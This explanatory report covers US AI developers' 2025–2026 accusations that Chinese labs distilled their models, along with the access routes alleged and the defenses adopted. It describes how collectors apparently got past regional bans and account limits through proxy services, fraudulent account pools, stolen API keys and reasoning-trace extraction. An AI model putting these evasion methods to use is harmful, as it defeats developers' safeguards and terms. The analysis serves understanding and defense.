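# Disclosures by US AI developers of coordinated distillation campaigns by Chinese labs, 2025–2026

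## What distillation is, and who has accused whom

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap models behave more like large ones. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused Chinese developers of covertly collecting the outputs of American models to train their own. Anthropic said the outputs numbered in the millions. It has accused seven companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), MiniMax, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM; trades abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi (MiMo) and SenseTime. In September 2026, three US government agencies named five of the seven and also StepFun. Most of the public evidence comes from the accusing companies' own logs, as reported by those companies.

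Suppose a company writes 1,000 physics questions and sends them to the teacher, which answers each in about 300 words. The company can then train the student on these answers without having people write worked solutions. For each question, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the company adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the token the teacher actually wrote a little more likely. The 1,000 answers provide at least 300,000 such predictions to learn from. Afterwards, the student tends to work through new physics questions as the teacher would, with similar steps in a similar order, and it often gets more of them right than before.

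If the company owns the teacher, the student can learn more from each answer. A language model does not produce a word directly. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might put 90% on "Canberra", 8% on "Sydney" and the remaining 2% on everything else. A developer with access to those numbers can train the student to match the whole list. At each position in the text, training then minimizes

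−Σ p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Someone who sees only the teacher's text gets "Canberra", so the sum reduces to a single term, −log p_student("Canberra"). The text doesn't show that Sydney is the likely wrong answer, or how much probability the teacher gives it. A collector could estimate this by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the replies, but that works only for very short answers. Long answers soon diverge, and after that their next words follow different text and can't be counted together.

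A paying customer is usually in this second situation. Customers send requests through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's model, and receive text back. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, makes the same distinction. It describes authorized distillers as sometimes having access to the teacher's internal probabilities or activations, while "adversarial" ones have only its outputs. It adds that the student's resulting abilities depend partly on how many outputs the collector can get. That probably helps explain why the alleged campaigns involved millions of requests.

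The physics example is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A short program can score a sum, but scoring an essay or a piece of advice may require another model, called a grader. A strong commercial model makes a good grader, so an outsider may want its scores as much as its answers. A Reuters report in The News explained distillation only as grading, in which an established model judges the answers of a newer one. Training on a model's answers and training on its scores both count as distillation, because both use the model's outputs.

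Many current models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. A student model can learn more from this reasoning trace than from the answer alone, because the trace includes the steps that led to the answer. Developers usually hide the trace and show customers a shortened version, the reasoning summary. The accusers also say that the collectors wanted examples of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

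### Permission, terms and concealment

The accusers do not object to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's first public accusation, calls it a widely used and legitimate training method and says that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that Google offers distillation to its cloud customers. The Forum's brief counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company, or when the teacher is an open model with a permissive license. Developers usually distill a model to make it small enough for a phone, cheaper to run, or faster to respond.

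The accusers object first to violations of their terms of use, which bar customers from using outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. The accused labs therefore could not have been ordinary Anthropic customers, even for purposes unrelated to training.

Anthropic says that the labs got access to Claude through proxy services, businesses that resell access to US models through many accounts. It says the accounts were fraudulent, meaning that they were opened with a false identity or payment method, or to get around the regional ban. Concealment alone is good evidence of evading the ban but rather weak evidence that anybody trained a model, because anyone in China who wants Claude for any purpose, including ordinary programming, has to get around the ban somehow.

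The accusers use different names for the practice and define it differently. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, uses the term "illicit" distillation for an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" in which someone copies what a model can do without permission. OpenAI's post of 30 September 2026, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, defines "adversarial" distillation more broadly, as "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another. A small, open experiment that broke the terms might fit OpenAI's definition but would not fit Anthropic's. The Forum's brief says only that adversarial distillation often involves covert access and often breaks a developer's terms or license. The element common to Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions is lack of permission. The term "unauthorized distillation",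 meaning distillation against the teacher's terms of use, describes that element without assuming anything about scale, secrecy or motive, which must be established case by case.

Accusers do not always distinguish between authorized and unauthorized distillation. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights under the very permissive Apache 2.0 license, so distilling it was authorized under the Forum's definition.

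A breach of terms is a breach of contract. The supplier can close the account or go to court, but the breach is not in itself a crime, and accounts of the dispute often fail to make this clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three labs of violating "corporate law", but the Anthropic sentence it then quoted mentions terms of service and regional access restrictions. The Google report calls the practice effectively a form of intellectual property theft, while also describing it as something people do with legitimate API access. Calling it theft does not settle whether a court would agree. A piece in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US government already has the legal authorities to respond. Some of the conduct around the alleged campaigns would be criminal whatever the buyer did with the model, such as paying with a stolen card. Anthropic alleges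 the use of stolen cards and stolen API credentials, though it attributes them to the proxy services.

Distillation differs from theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the entire model and can run it at once, whereas a distilled student has its own weights and picks up only what shows in the teacher's text. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, treats the two as separate threats, although it uses the language of stealing for both. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, gives Linwei Ding as his example of theft from inside a company. Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than two thousand pages of documents, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of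 economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In its September case, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that the operators had manipulated the model through its ordinary interactions and had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

### The disclosures

The first complaints were about DeepSeek. Shortly after the company released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times.

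The formal statements followed a year later, and several went straight to lawmakers. OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China and also released it publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. Anthropic addressed its complaint about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI, according to a report carried by Euronext. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. The accusers also have a commercial interest. Bloomberg observed that many Chinese models carry no monthly subscription, which threatens companies that have spent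 billions and charge for access. These interests don't make the accusers' figures wrong, but they are a reason to want someone else to check them.

The latest statement, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, is mostly about defenses; its best-known number comes from the company's own tests of how often an attacker can extract hidden reasoning, which O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarized. In order of date, the disclosures are these:

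| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Form | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Memo to the House China committee, reported in the Taipei Times | No count in press accounts |
| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | No company named | Threat report | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Company post | Over 16 million exchanges |
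| 10 June | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab | Letter to two senators, reported by Euronext | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Joint advisory | "Billions of tokens" |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Threat report | Over 151 million exchanges, for Alibaba alone |
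| 30 September | OpenAI | Individuals associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | Company post | Earliest activity in the first week of July |
| 20 November | OpenAI | Chiefly about defenses | Company post | Success of extraction in its own tests down from 54.0% to 0.2%, per O’Shei |

The figures are not directly comparable because Google counted prompts, the agencies counted tokens, and Anthropic counts exchanges, each made up of one request to a model and its reply. Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping weeks, so adding them would count some traffic twice.

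The White House also made an accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly China-based actors.

Most of the accused companies have been named by only one US developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the only two that both OpenAI and Anthropic have singled out. Anthropic is the only developer to accuse Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu by name, though the agencies support its accusations. Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's September report, and StepFun only in the government advisory. OpenAI may be accusing more organizations than it named, since Mahmood quotes its February memo as referring to "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university labs.

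The accusations often refer to people or accounts linked to a company rather than to the company itself. OpenAI's memo, in the passage Reuters quoted, refers to "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", and the letter about Alibaba refers to affiliated operators. In September OpenAI tied a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Headlines tend to drop such qualifications. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026), for example, presents the lab itself as the accused. Activity on an employee's account does not establish that the company decided to train on what the account collected. Anthropic usually attributes the activity directly to the company, writing that DeepSeek or Moonshot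 did it.

### What Google and xAI have alleged

In April, Mahmood testified to the committee that all the major US developers, "including Google, Anthropic, and xAI", had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. This is clearly true of Anthropic but harder to support for Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models).

The Google source in his footnote is the February threat report, which names no Chinese company as a distiller. It attributes the attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally". The one campaign it describes consisted of more than 100,000 prompts instructing Gemini, Google's model, to keep its thinking in the main language of the user's question. Google took the breadth of the questions as a sign of an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It did not say which languages, or who sent the prompts.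 Elsewhere the same report identifies several China-based hacking groups and describes how each misused Gemini, so Google was not generally reluctant to name Chinese actors. Google may still have suspected Chinese firms of distillation and chosen not to say so.

Others have accused Chinese labs of distilling Google's Gemini models. The FDD brief mentions claims by some developers that DeepSeek used Gemini for its updated R1 model in mid-2025, and the joint advisory lists Gemini versions among the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled.

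For xAI, the testimony cites only the company's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 and quotes nothing from it. The framework is a general safety policy that predates every disclosure in the table by about six months or more. In the advisory, the agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled Grok 4 and Moonshot distilled Grok Code Fast-1, among other models. Mahmood's sentence is a witness's account of what xAI has said, so it should carry less weight than a statement from xAI that names a company and gives a figure.

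## Accounts, proxies and resellers: how access was gained

Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab's request to Claude has to look as if it came from somebody else. In the route Anthropic described in February 2026, the lab pays a proxy service and sends it the request. The proxy service forwards the request through one of the many accounts it controls, either to Anthropic's API or to a cloud company that also sells access to Claude. The answer returns by the same route.

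Anthropic can see the account's registered name, its payment method, the network address that sent the request, and usually the text of the prompt. None of these necessarily identifies the lab. If the request goes through a cloud company, that company handles sign-up and billing, so the records that might connect two accounts are split between that company and Anthropic.

In the Chinese grey market these proxy services are called "transfer stations", and AI labs are only some of their customers. Anthropic's September report describes several others. One platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A single account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft a grant application for virus research in about an hour. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run thousands of AI personas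 on dating apps. Anthropic also says that some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them to labs, so a lab can get Claude's answers without sending any requests itself.

### Hydra clusters and account pools

Anthropic calls the larger networks "hydra clusters". When Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it with a new one, and because the traffic is spread over Anthropic's API and several clouds, closing one account doesn't stop it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. That figure is the size of the reseller's whole network, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of the traffic was distillation. A lab that bought access from the reseller may have accounted for a small part of its business or most of it.

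Anthropic says the operators use stolen API keys as well as fake or stolen payment cards. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account to bill, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. A separate case in the September report illustrates how such keys can be stolen, though Anthropic does not connect it to distillation. A hacker whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters criminal collective searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that programmers had left in the code. The collective also stole AI keys during its break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks.

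The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work over several channels so that none gets overloaded. Developers limit how many requests an account may send per minute, so a collector who splits a job across fifty accounts can finish it up to fifty times faster, and can continue if one of them closes. Unrelated customers are unlikely to share payment methods and start and stop together, so the pattern is decent evidence that one operator ran the accounts. It is weaker evidence of who that operator was, since a proxy service may balance the load for all its customers at once.

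In February Anthropic counted hundreds of Moonshot accounts of various types, which reached Claude by several routes, and said that this variety made the campaign harder to recognize as one operation. A consumer subscription and a cloud account, for example, share few details that a search could match. By the summer, Anthropic described a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts carrying Moonshot's traffic. Most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic does business and a new customer would not stand out.

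The fullest description concerns Alibaba, which Anthropic says reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts, one with nearly 5,000 accounts. The operators of that pool used residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from a household. They registered with disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card. Many people use such addresses and cards for privacy, so neither proves fraud on its own.

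When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. The other pool must already have existed, so either Alibaba had prepared for a ban or it was buying from a supplier with accounts to spare. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and concluded that different organizations often use the same proxy networks. This sharing makes an outside supplier the more likely explanation, and makes it harder to tell which company sent a given request.

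Dividing Anthropic's exchange counts by the number of accounts and the number of days gives a rough idea of how busy each account was. The table's figure of 25,000 accounts comes from Anthropic's June letter to the two senators, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The other account numbers come from the September report.

| Activity alleged by Anthropic (2026) | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day (calculated) |
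|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-affiliated operators, 22 April to 5 June | about 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over ten days in June | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests forwarded over ten days | 5,380 | under 6 |

These averages assume that every account stayed open for the whole period and carried no other traffic. An account that Anthropic closed after two days would have handled many more requests per day while it was open. Six requests a day is light use. Even 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, is possible for a single customer, because a coding agent sends a new request at each step of its work and can send hundreds in an afternoon. A cap on each account's usage would have caught only some of this activity, which is probably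 why Anthropic puts so much effort into finding links between accounts.

### The price of a shared subscription

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese AI companies saved money by buying American developers' premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of programmers. The saving is possible because API customers pay for every token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, such as $200 for ChatGPT Pro, to use the model up to a limit. Developers can set the fee well below the value of the full allowance because most subscribers use only part of it.

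Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200 plan allows use that would cost $2,000 on the API, and that the average subscriber uses $150 worth. The developer makes money on the average subscriber. Ten programmers who share one login and use up the whole allowance each get $200 worth of use for $20, and the developer may well lose money on them. A lab that collects training data can also use up the whole allowance, since its software can keep a subscription at its limit day and night.

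Resellers can exploit the same gap and others like it. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, lists the kinds of account that users said OpenAI had closed in a wave of bans on 8 November. Many involved cheap access. Some people had resold free API credits, split the seats of a team plan, or used software that lets others use a subscription to OpenAI's coding tool like an API. Others had registered in Turkey, the Philippines or Egypt, where subscriptions cost less, or had signed up as students.

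To detect cheap access of this kind, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to compare what each account pays with how much it uses. They also advise looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions with the throughput of a large enterprise. These signs suggest sharing or resale, but developers cannot tell from them what the buyers did with the answers. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

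### The reseller that Anthropic ties to MiniMax

Anthropic says most of the labs were customers of proxy services. It alleges that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose who owns it. The company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations with American models as training data.

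If that is right, the arrangement is clever because a reseller sees every prompt and answer that passes through it. Its customers pay for the traffic and supply realistic questions that a lab would otherwise have to write or buy.

The evidence that Anthropic has published is thin, though. The choice of models proves little, because customers in China can get Chinese models easily and cheaply without a transfer station, so any reseller might offer only American ones. The hidden ownership would be much better evidence, since a company with an innocent sideline has less reason to conceal it. But Anthropic neither names the shell company nor explains how it linked the company to MiniMax, so outsiders can't check the ownership themselves. Even if they could, ownership would show that MiniMax was able to save the conversations, but not that it trained on them.

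### OpenAI's account of DeepSeek's methods

OpenAI's complaints about access predate Anthropic's. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. In its February 2026 memo to the House committee, OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defenses, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached the company's models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests.

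A router gives its customers one account for many companies' models and forwards each request to the model they choose. Many American and European developers use routers openly. The company that receives a request may see only that it came from the router. The NSA, CISA and FBI call such services aggregators, list them among the routes for distillation, and say the services automatically obscure details about the user. A request from a DeepSeek employee could therefore look much the same to OpenAI as one from a start-up in Berlin.

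OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from American models in "programmatic ways", meaning that software sends the requests and stores the replies. Every business that uses an API does this. It matters more alongside the routers, because one would expect a lab gathering training data to automate collection and disguise the sender. But one would expect the same of a lab testing its rivals' models, which AI companies do all the time, and the press accounts of the memo don't include a volume that might help distinguish the two.

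In the memo, OpenAI also described networks of "unauthorized resellers" of its services, and said that distillation had persisted and grown more sophisticated even though it had cracked down on users who broke its terms. It tied most of the activity to China and some to Russia. It said the other Chinese companies' and university labs' usage would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), but that wording does not claim that anyone used it to build one.

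### Legal sales through Singapore

Some Chinese companies can buy American models under their own names. The Financial Times reported on 9 July 2026, according to 台灣產經新聞網, that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the US Defense Department's "1260H" list of firms that it says have links to China's military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing. The sales were legal because US export rules restricted supply to mainland China but not to Singapore. The rules blocked direct access to a few of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but did not generally prevent companies headquartered in China from buying advanced AI software.

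OpenAI replied that it forbids direct access from inside China but allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from countries it supports. Anthropic refuses to serve such companies wherever they are.

An engineer at an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be an ordinary OpenAI customer but violate Anthropic's rules by using its models for the same task. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counts may exist only because it offers these companies no legitimate ones. Subsidiaries that OpenAI accepts don't have that reason to hide. If OpenAI found one of them also using disguised accounts, that would be more suspicious than it is at Anthropic.

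Legal access doesn't rule out distillation either. A subsidiary with a genuine contract could save a model's answers and pass them to the parent company's researchers, in breach of the terms. OpenAI would at least know who held the account and could pursue a company in Singapore under the contract. The Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times story does not suggest that any of the subsidiaries did this, and of the three parent companies, only Alibaba is among those that Anthropic or the US agencies accuse. But the sales are hard to reconcile with the industry's warnings, because two of the American companies asking Washington for help against Chinese labs were supplying Alibaba subsidiaries at the time.

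### Banning networks instead of accounts

The developers first responded by banning groups of accounts, because closing accounts one at a time does little against an operator with thousands of them. Anthropic tries to identify the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts and then acts against the whole group. OpenAI also closes accounts in coordinated networks, from several thousand to tens of thousands each week, and the rate has risen markedly since the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's post of 20 November. The stated aim is to make collectors get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

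The largest network that Anthropic described in February had about as many accounts as OpenAI bans in one of its heavier weeks. The weekly figure is hard to read as a measure of success, because bans rise both when a developer gets better at spotting fraudulent accounts and when operators open more of them. Distinguishing the two requires data on how long a fraudulent account survives and how much it collects before it closes. A network that loses 10,000 accounts a week is in trouble if each is banned after an hour of use, but it may treat the bans as a running cost if each lasts a month.

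Anthropic reported in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that early evidence showed new methods cutting the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, this figure refers to the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract. It therefore gives little information about accounts, and a lab without access to the reasoning can still collect ordinary answers. 杨 also reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation.

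There is better evidence that banned users return quickly. Alibaba had its other pool. The platform for life-science researchers is an even clearer case, although it had nothing to do with distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through other companies. If one operator can do this, a well-funded lab presumably can too. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some collectors use software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks the current one.

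Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to open. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorized resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require account holders to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain why people favored these routes, but such programs typically offer discounts, free credits or higher limits. They also have to admit people with little commercial history, which makes it hard to tell a reseller's fake start-up from a real new one.

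OpenAI acted more directly against resale in November. Around the start of the month, it began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, 机器之心 reported. A new usage policy, due to take effect on 20 November, required intermediaries that provide access to its models to get approval. The rule gives OpenAI a simpler case against a transfer station, since it only has to show that the service ran without approval, not that any of the traffic was distillation.

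All of these checks verify who opened an account, but not who is using it. A real student with a real card can pass verification and then rent out the login. Having to pay the student raises a reseller's costs and probably limits how many accounts one operator can assemble, but it won't stop a lab that is willing to pay the higher price.

### Comparing notes between companies

A collector who splits a job among several developers and cloud providers can look small to each of them. For example, 9,000 accounts might be split evenly among three companies and paid for with the same few hundred cards. Each company would see only 3,000 accounts and might notice nothing odd about the cards it has on file. If the companies compared lists, they would find the same cards on all three. This is the reason to share indicators, which are technical details, such as network addresses or payment patterns,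 that help another company recognize the same operator.

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing such indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a joint effort by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to 台灣產經新聞網. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want the exchange to include cloud platforms and aggregators. That seems sensible, because those businesses may hold sign-up records that the model developer lacks.

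Privacy protections limit how much information there is to share. Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of their requests. Hospitals and law firms, for instance, have good reasons to want this. Anthropic found that the platform for life-science researchers used a service of this kind to hide what its users were asking. Without stored prompts, investigators must rely on account details and traffic patterns, which help identify a reseller but do not show whether a customer is collecting training data.

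### The cost to other customers

On 8 November 2026, users on Reddit and in Chinese developer forums reported that OpenAI had suddenly shut their ChatGPT accounts. They included subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, some of whom said they had received no notice, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). The closed accounts included resold and shared ones, but 机器之心 also noted complaints from people who said only they had used their accounts, in one case to read academic papers on the free version. Other sole users said their accounts still worked. People lost saved prompts, the context of unfinished projects and material they owed to clients.

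Nobody outside OpenAI could say at the time why it had closed these accounts. 机器之心 considered a crackdown on resale and distillation one of the more plausible explanations, along with the new device limits and the coming policy change. It thought it less likely that OpenAI was freeing up computing capacity before a new model, or that frequent changes of network address had triggered automatic fraud checks. OpenAI's post twelve days later makes the crackdown explanation more likely, but doesn't show how many of the closures were mistakes. Users' statements are poor evidence on that, since someone who had been reselling access might well deny it.

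OpenAI has made this kind of mistake before. It had recently banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over some reverse engineering, then restored the account 11 days later with an apology. A large company can perhaps wait 11 days for an appeal, but the delay could ruin a freelancer in the middle of a job.

Anthropic's newer defenses act on single requests as well as accounts. Mistakes about single requests do less harm than mistakes about accounts, but they happen more often. Anthropic's classifiers, models that sort requests into suspicious and harmless, wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If these errors are spread evenly across customers, a business that sends a million legitimate requests a month could still have up to a thousand of them wrongly flagged. Anthropic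 may also charge for blocked requests.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the collector ends up with worse training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would go on paying for slightly worse answers without knowing it, whereas one who loses an account can at least appeal. The labs may be more likely than ordinary customers to notice, since the agencies say that the more sophisticated collectors already test the quality of the responses they receive for signs of such countermeasures.

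Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The trade-off is especially awkward with transfer stations because their ordinary customers send requests through the same accounts as the labs. A developer that bans the whole network also cuts off those customers.

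## Which capabilities were targeted, and how outputs became training data

Besides copying an American model's answers, a lab can use the model to score another model's attempts, write new exercises, or clean up text from other sources. In the February memo that Mahmood quotes, OpenAI accused Chinese companies of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", and Anthropic has published enough detail to work out what most of the stages do. Almost every stage starts with a request that an ordinary customer might send.

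### From a prompt to a training record

In February Anthropic published an approximation of prompts it had seen many times. In it, the user tells Claude that it is "an expert data analyst" and asks for insights based on real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many consultants and shop owners write similar prompts, and Anthropic concedes that such a prompt may seem benign on its own.

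Suppose a collector adds a small invented table to the prompt. It lists the sales and opening hours of ten bakeries in March and April, and the collector asks why total sales fell by 8 percent. Claude divides sales by hours for each shop. Nine shops sold about as much per hour as before but were open for fewer hours, while the tenth kept the same hours and sold a fifth less. Claude concludes that the tenth shop needs a closer look.

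The collector's software saves the exchange as a record. The input is the instructions, the table and the question, and the target is Claude's working and conclusion. Because the prompt asks for complete reasoning, the target includes the comparison of sales per hour as well as the answer, "the tenth shop". A program can redo the divisions and discard the record if Claude got one wrong. Another can delete any sentence in which Claude names itself, so that the student model doesn't learn to call itself Claude. The record then joins thousands of others in a file for supervised fine-tuning.

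Toner and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describe the outputs as synthetic data, meaning training material that a model wrote. Toner adds that this data is only one part of a larger training process. It can let a developer speed up or skip some stages but can't reproduce a model wholesale. DeepSeek has openly used the same method with its own model as the teacher. In January 2025, it had R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them using only supervised fine-tuning, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026).

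A single record barely improves the student model, so the collector needs variety. Its software replaces the bakeries with hospital wards, factories or websites and rewords the instructions slightly before sending each new request. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It lists three hallmarks of distillation: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training.

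Legitimate apps can also send repetitive requests. A company that sells a data-analysis app puts the same instructions in front of every customer's question, and a popular app could easily send tens of thousands of requests a week. But it would normally send them from its own account and have little reason to keep rewording the instructions.

Even repetition across many fraudulent accounts doesn't prove distillation. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's September report sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks through such accounts, using an ordinary-looking role-play prompt, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that the studio trained a model on any of them. Identifying distillation therefore depends largely on the content of the requests. Interpreting that content takes judgment, because the abilities most worth copying are also the ones customers pay for. A note accompanying a Latent Space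 discussion of distillation makes the general point that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether someone intends to train a model.

### Grades, exercises and cleaning

The bakery question can produce training data even if Claude never answers it. In RL, the student might answer it eight times. The collector sends each answer to Claude with a rubric that gives two points for comparing sales per hour and one for naming the tenth shop, and subtracts one for an invented cause. Claude scores each answer, and the score becomes the student's reward. The student learns some of Claude's judgment about what a good answer looks like, without training on any text Claude wrote.

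Anthropic says DeepSeek sent rubric-based grading tasks that used Claude as a reward model, the part of a reinforcement learning (RL) system that supplies the scores. Anthropic later said that Xiaomi and Zhipu also had Claude judge answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that this helps much. He argues that graders in RL are messy and that Chinese labs couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable this way.

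Cost would be a real obstacle if Claude had to score every attempt. At sixteen attempts per question, the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cover fewer than 10,000 questions, even if every exchange was used for grading. A lab could avoid this by collecting a moderate number of Claude's grades and training its own cheap grader to imitate them. Anthropic has not said whether DeepSeek did that.

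RL also needs a supply of exercises, each with a way to check the result. A collector could ask Claude for 500 more tables like the bakery one, each with one odd shop, and for a program that tests whether an answer names that shop. The student then practices on these tables and may find methods that Claude would not have used. In February Anthropic said the campaigns had two goals, to collect good answers for direct training and to create tens of thousands of unique tasks for RL. In September it said Zhipu had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests.

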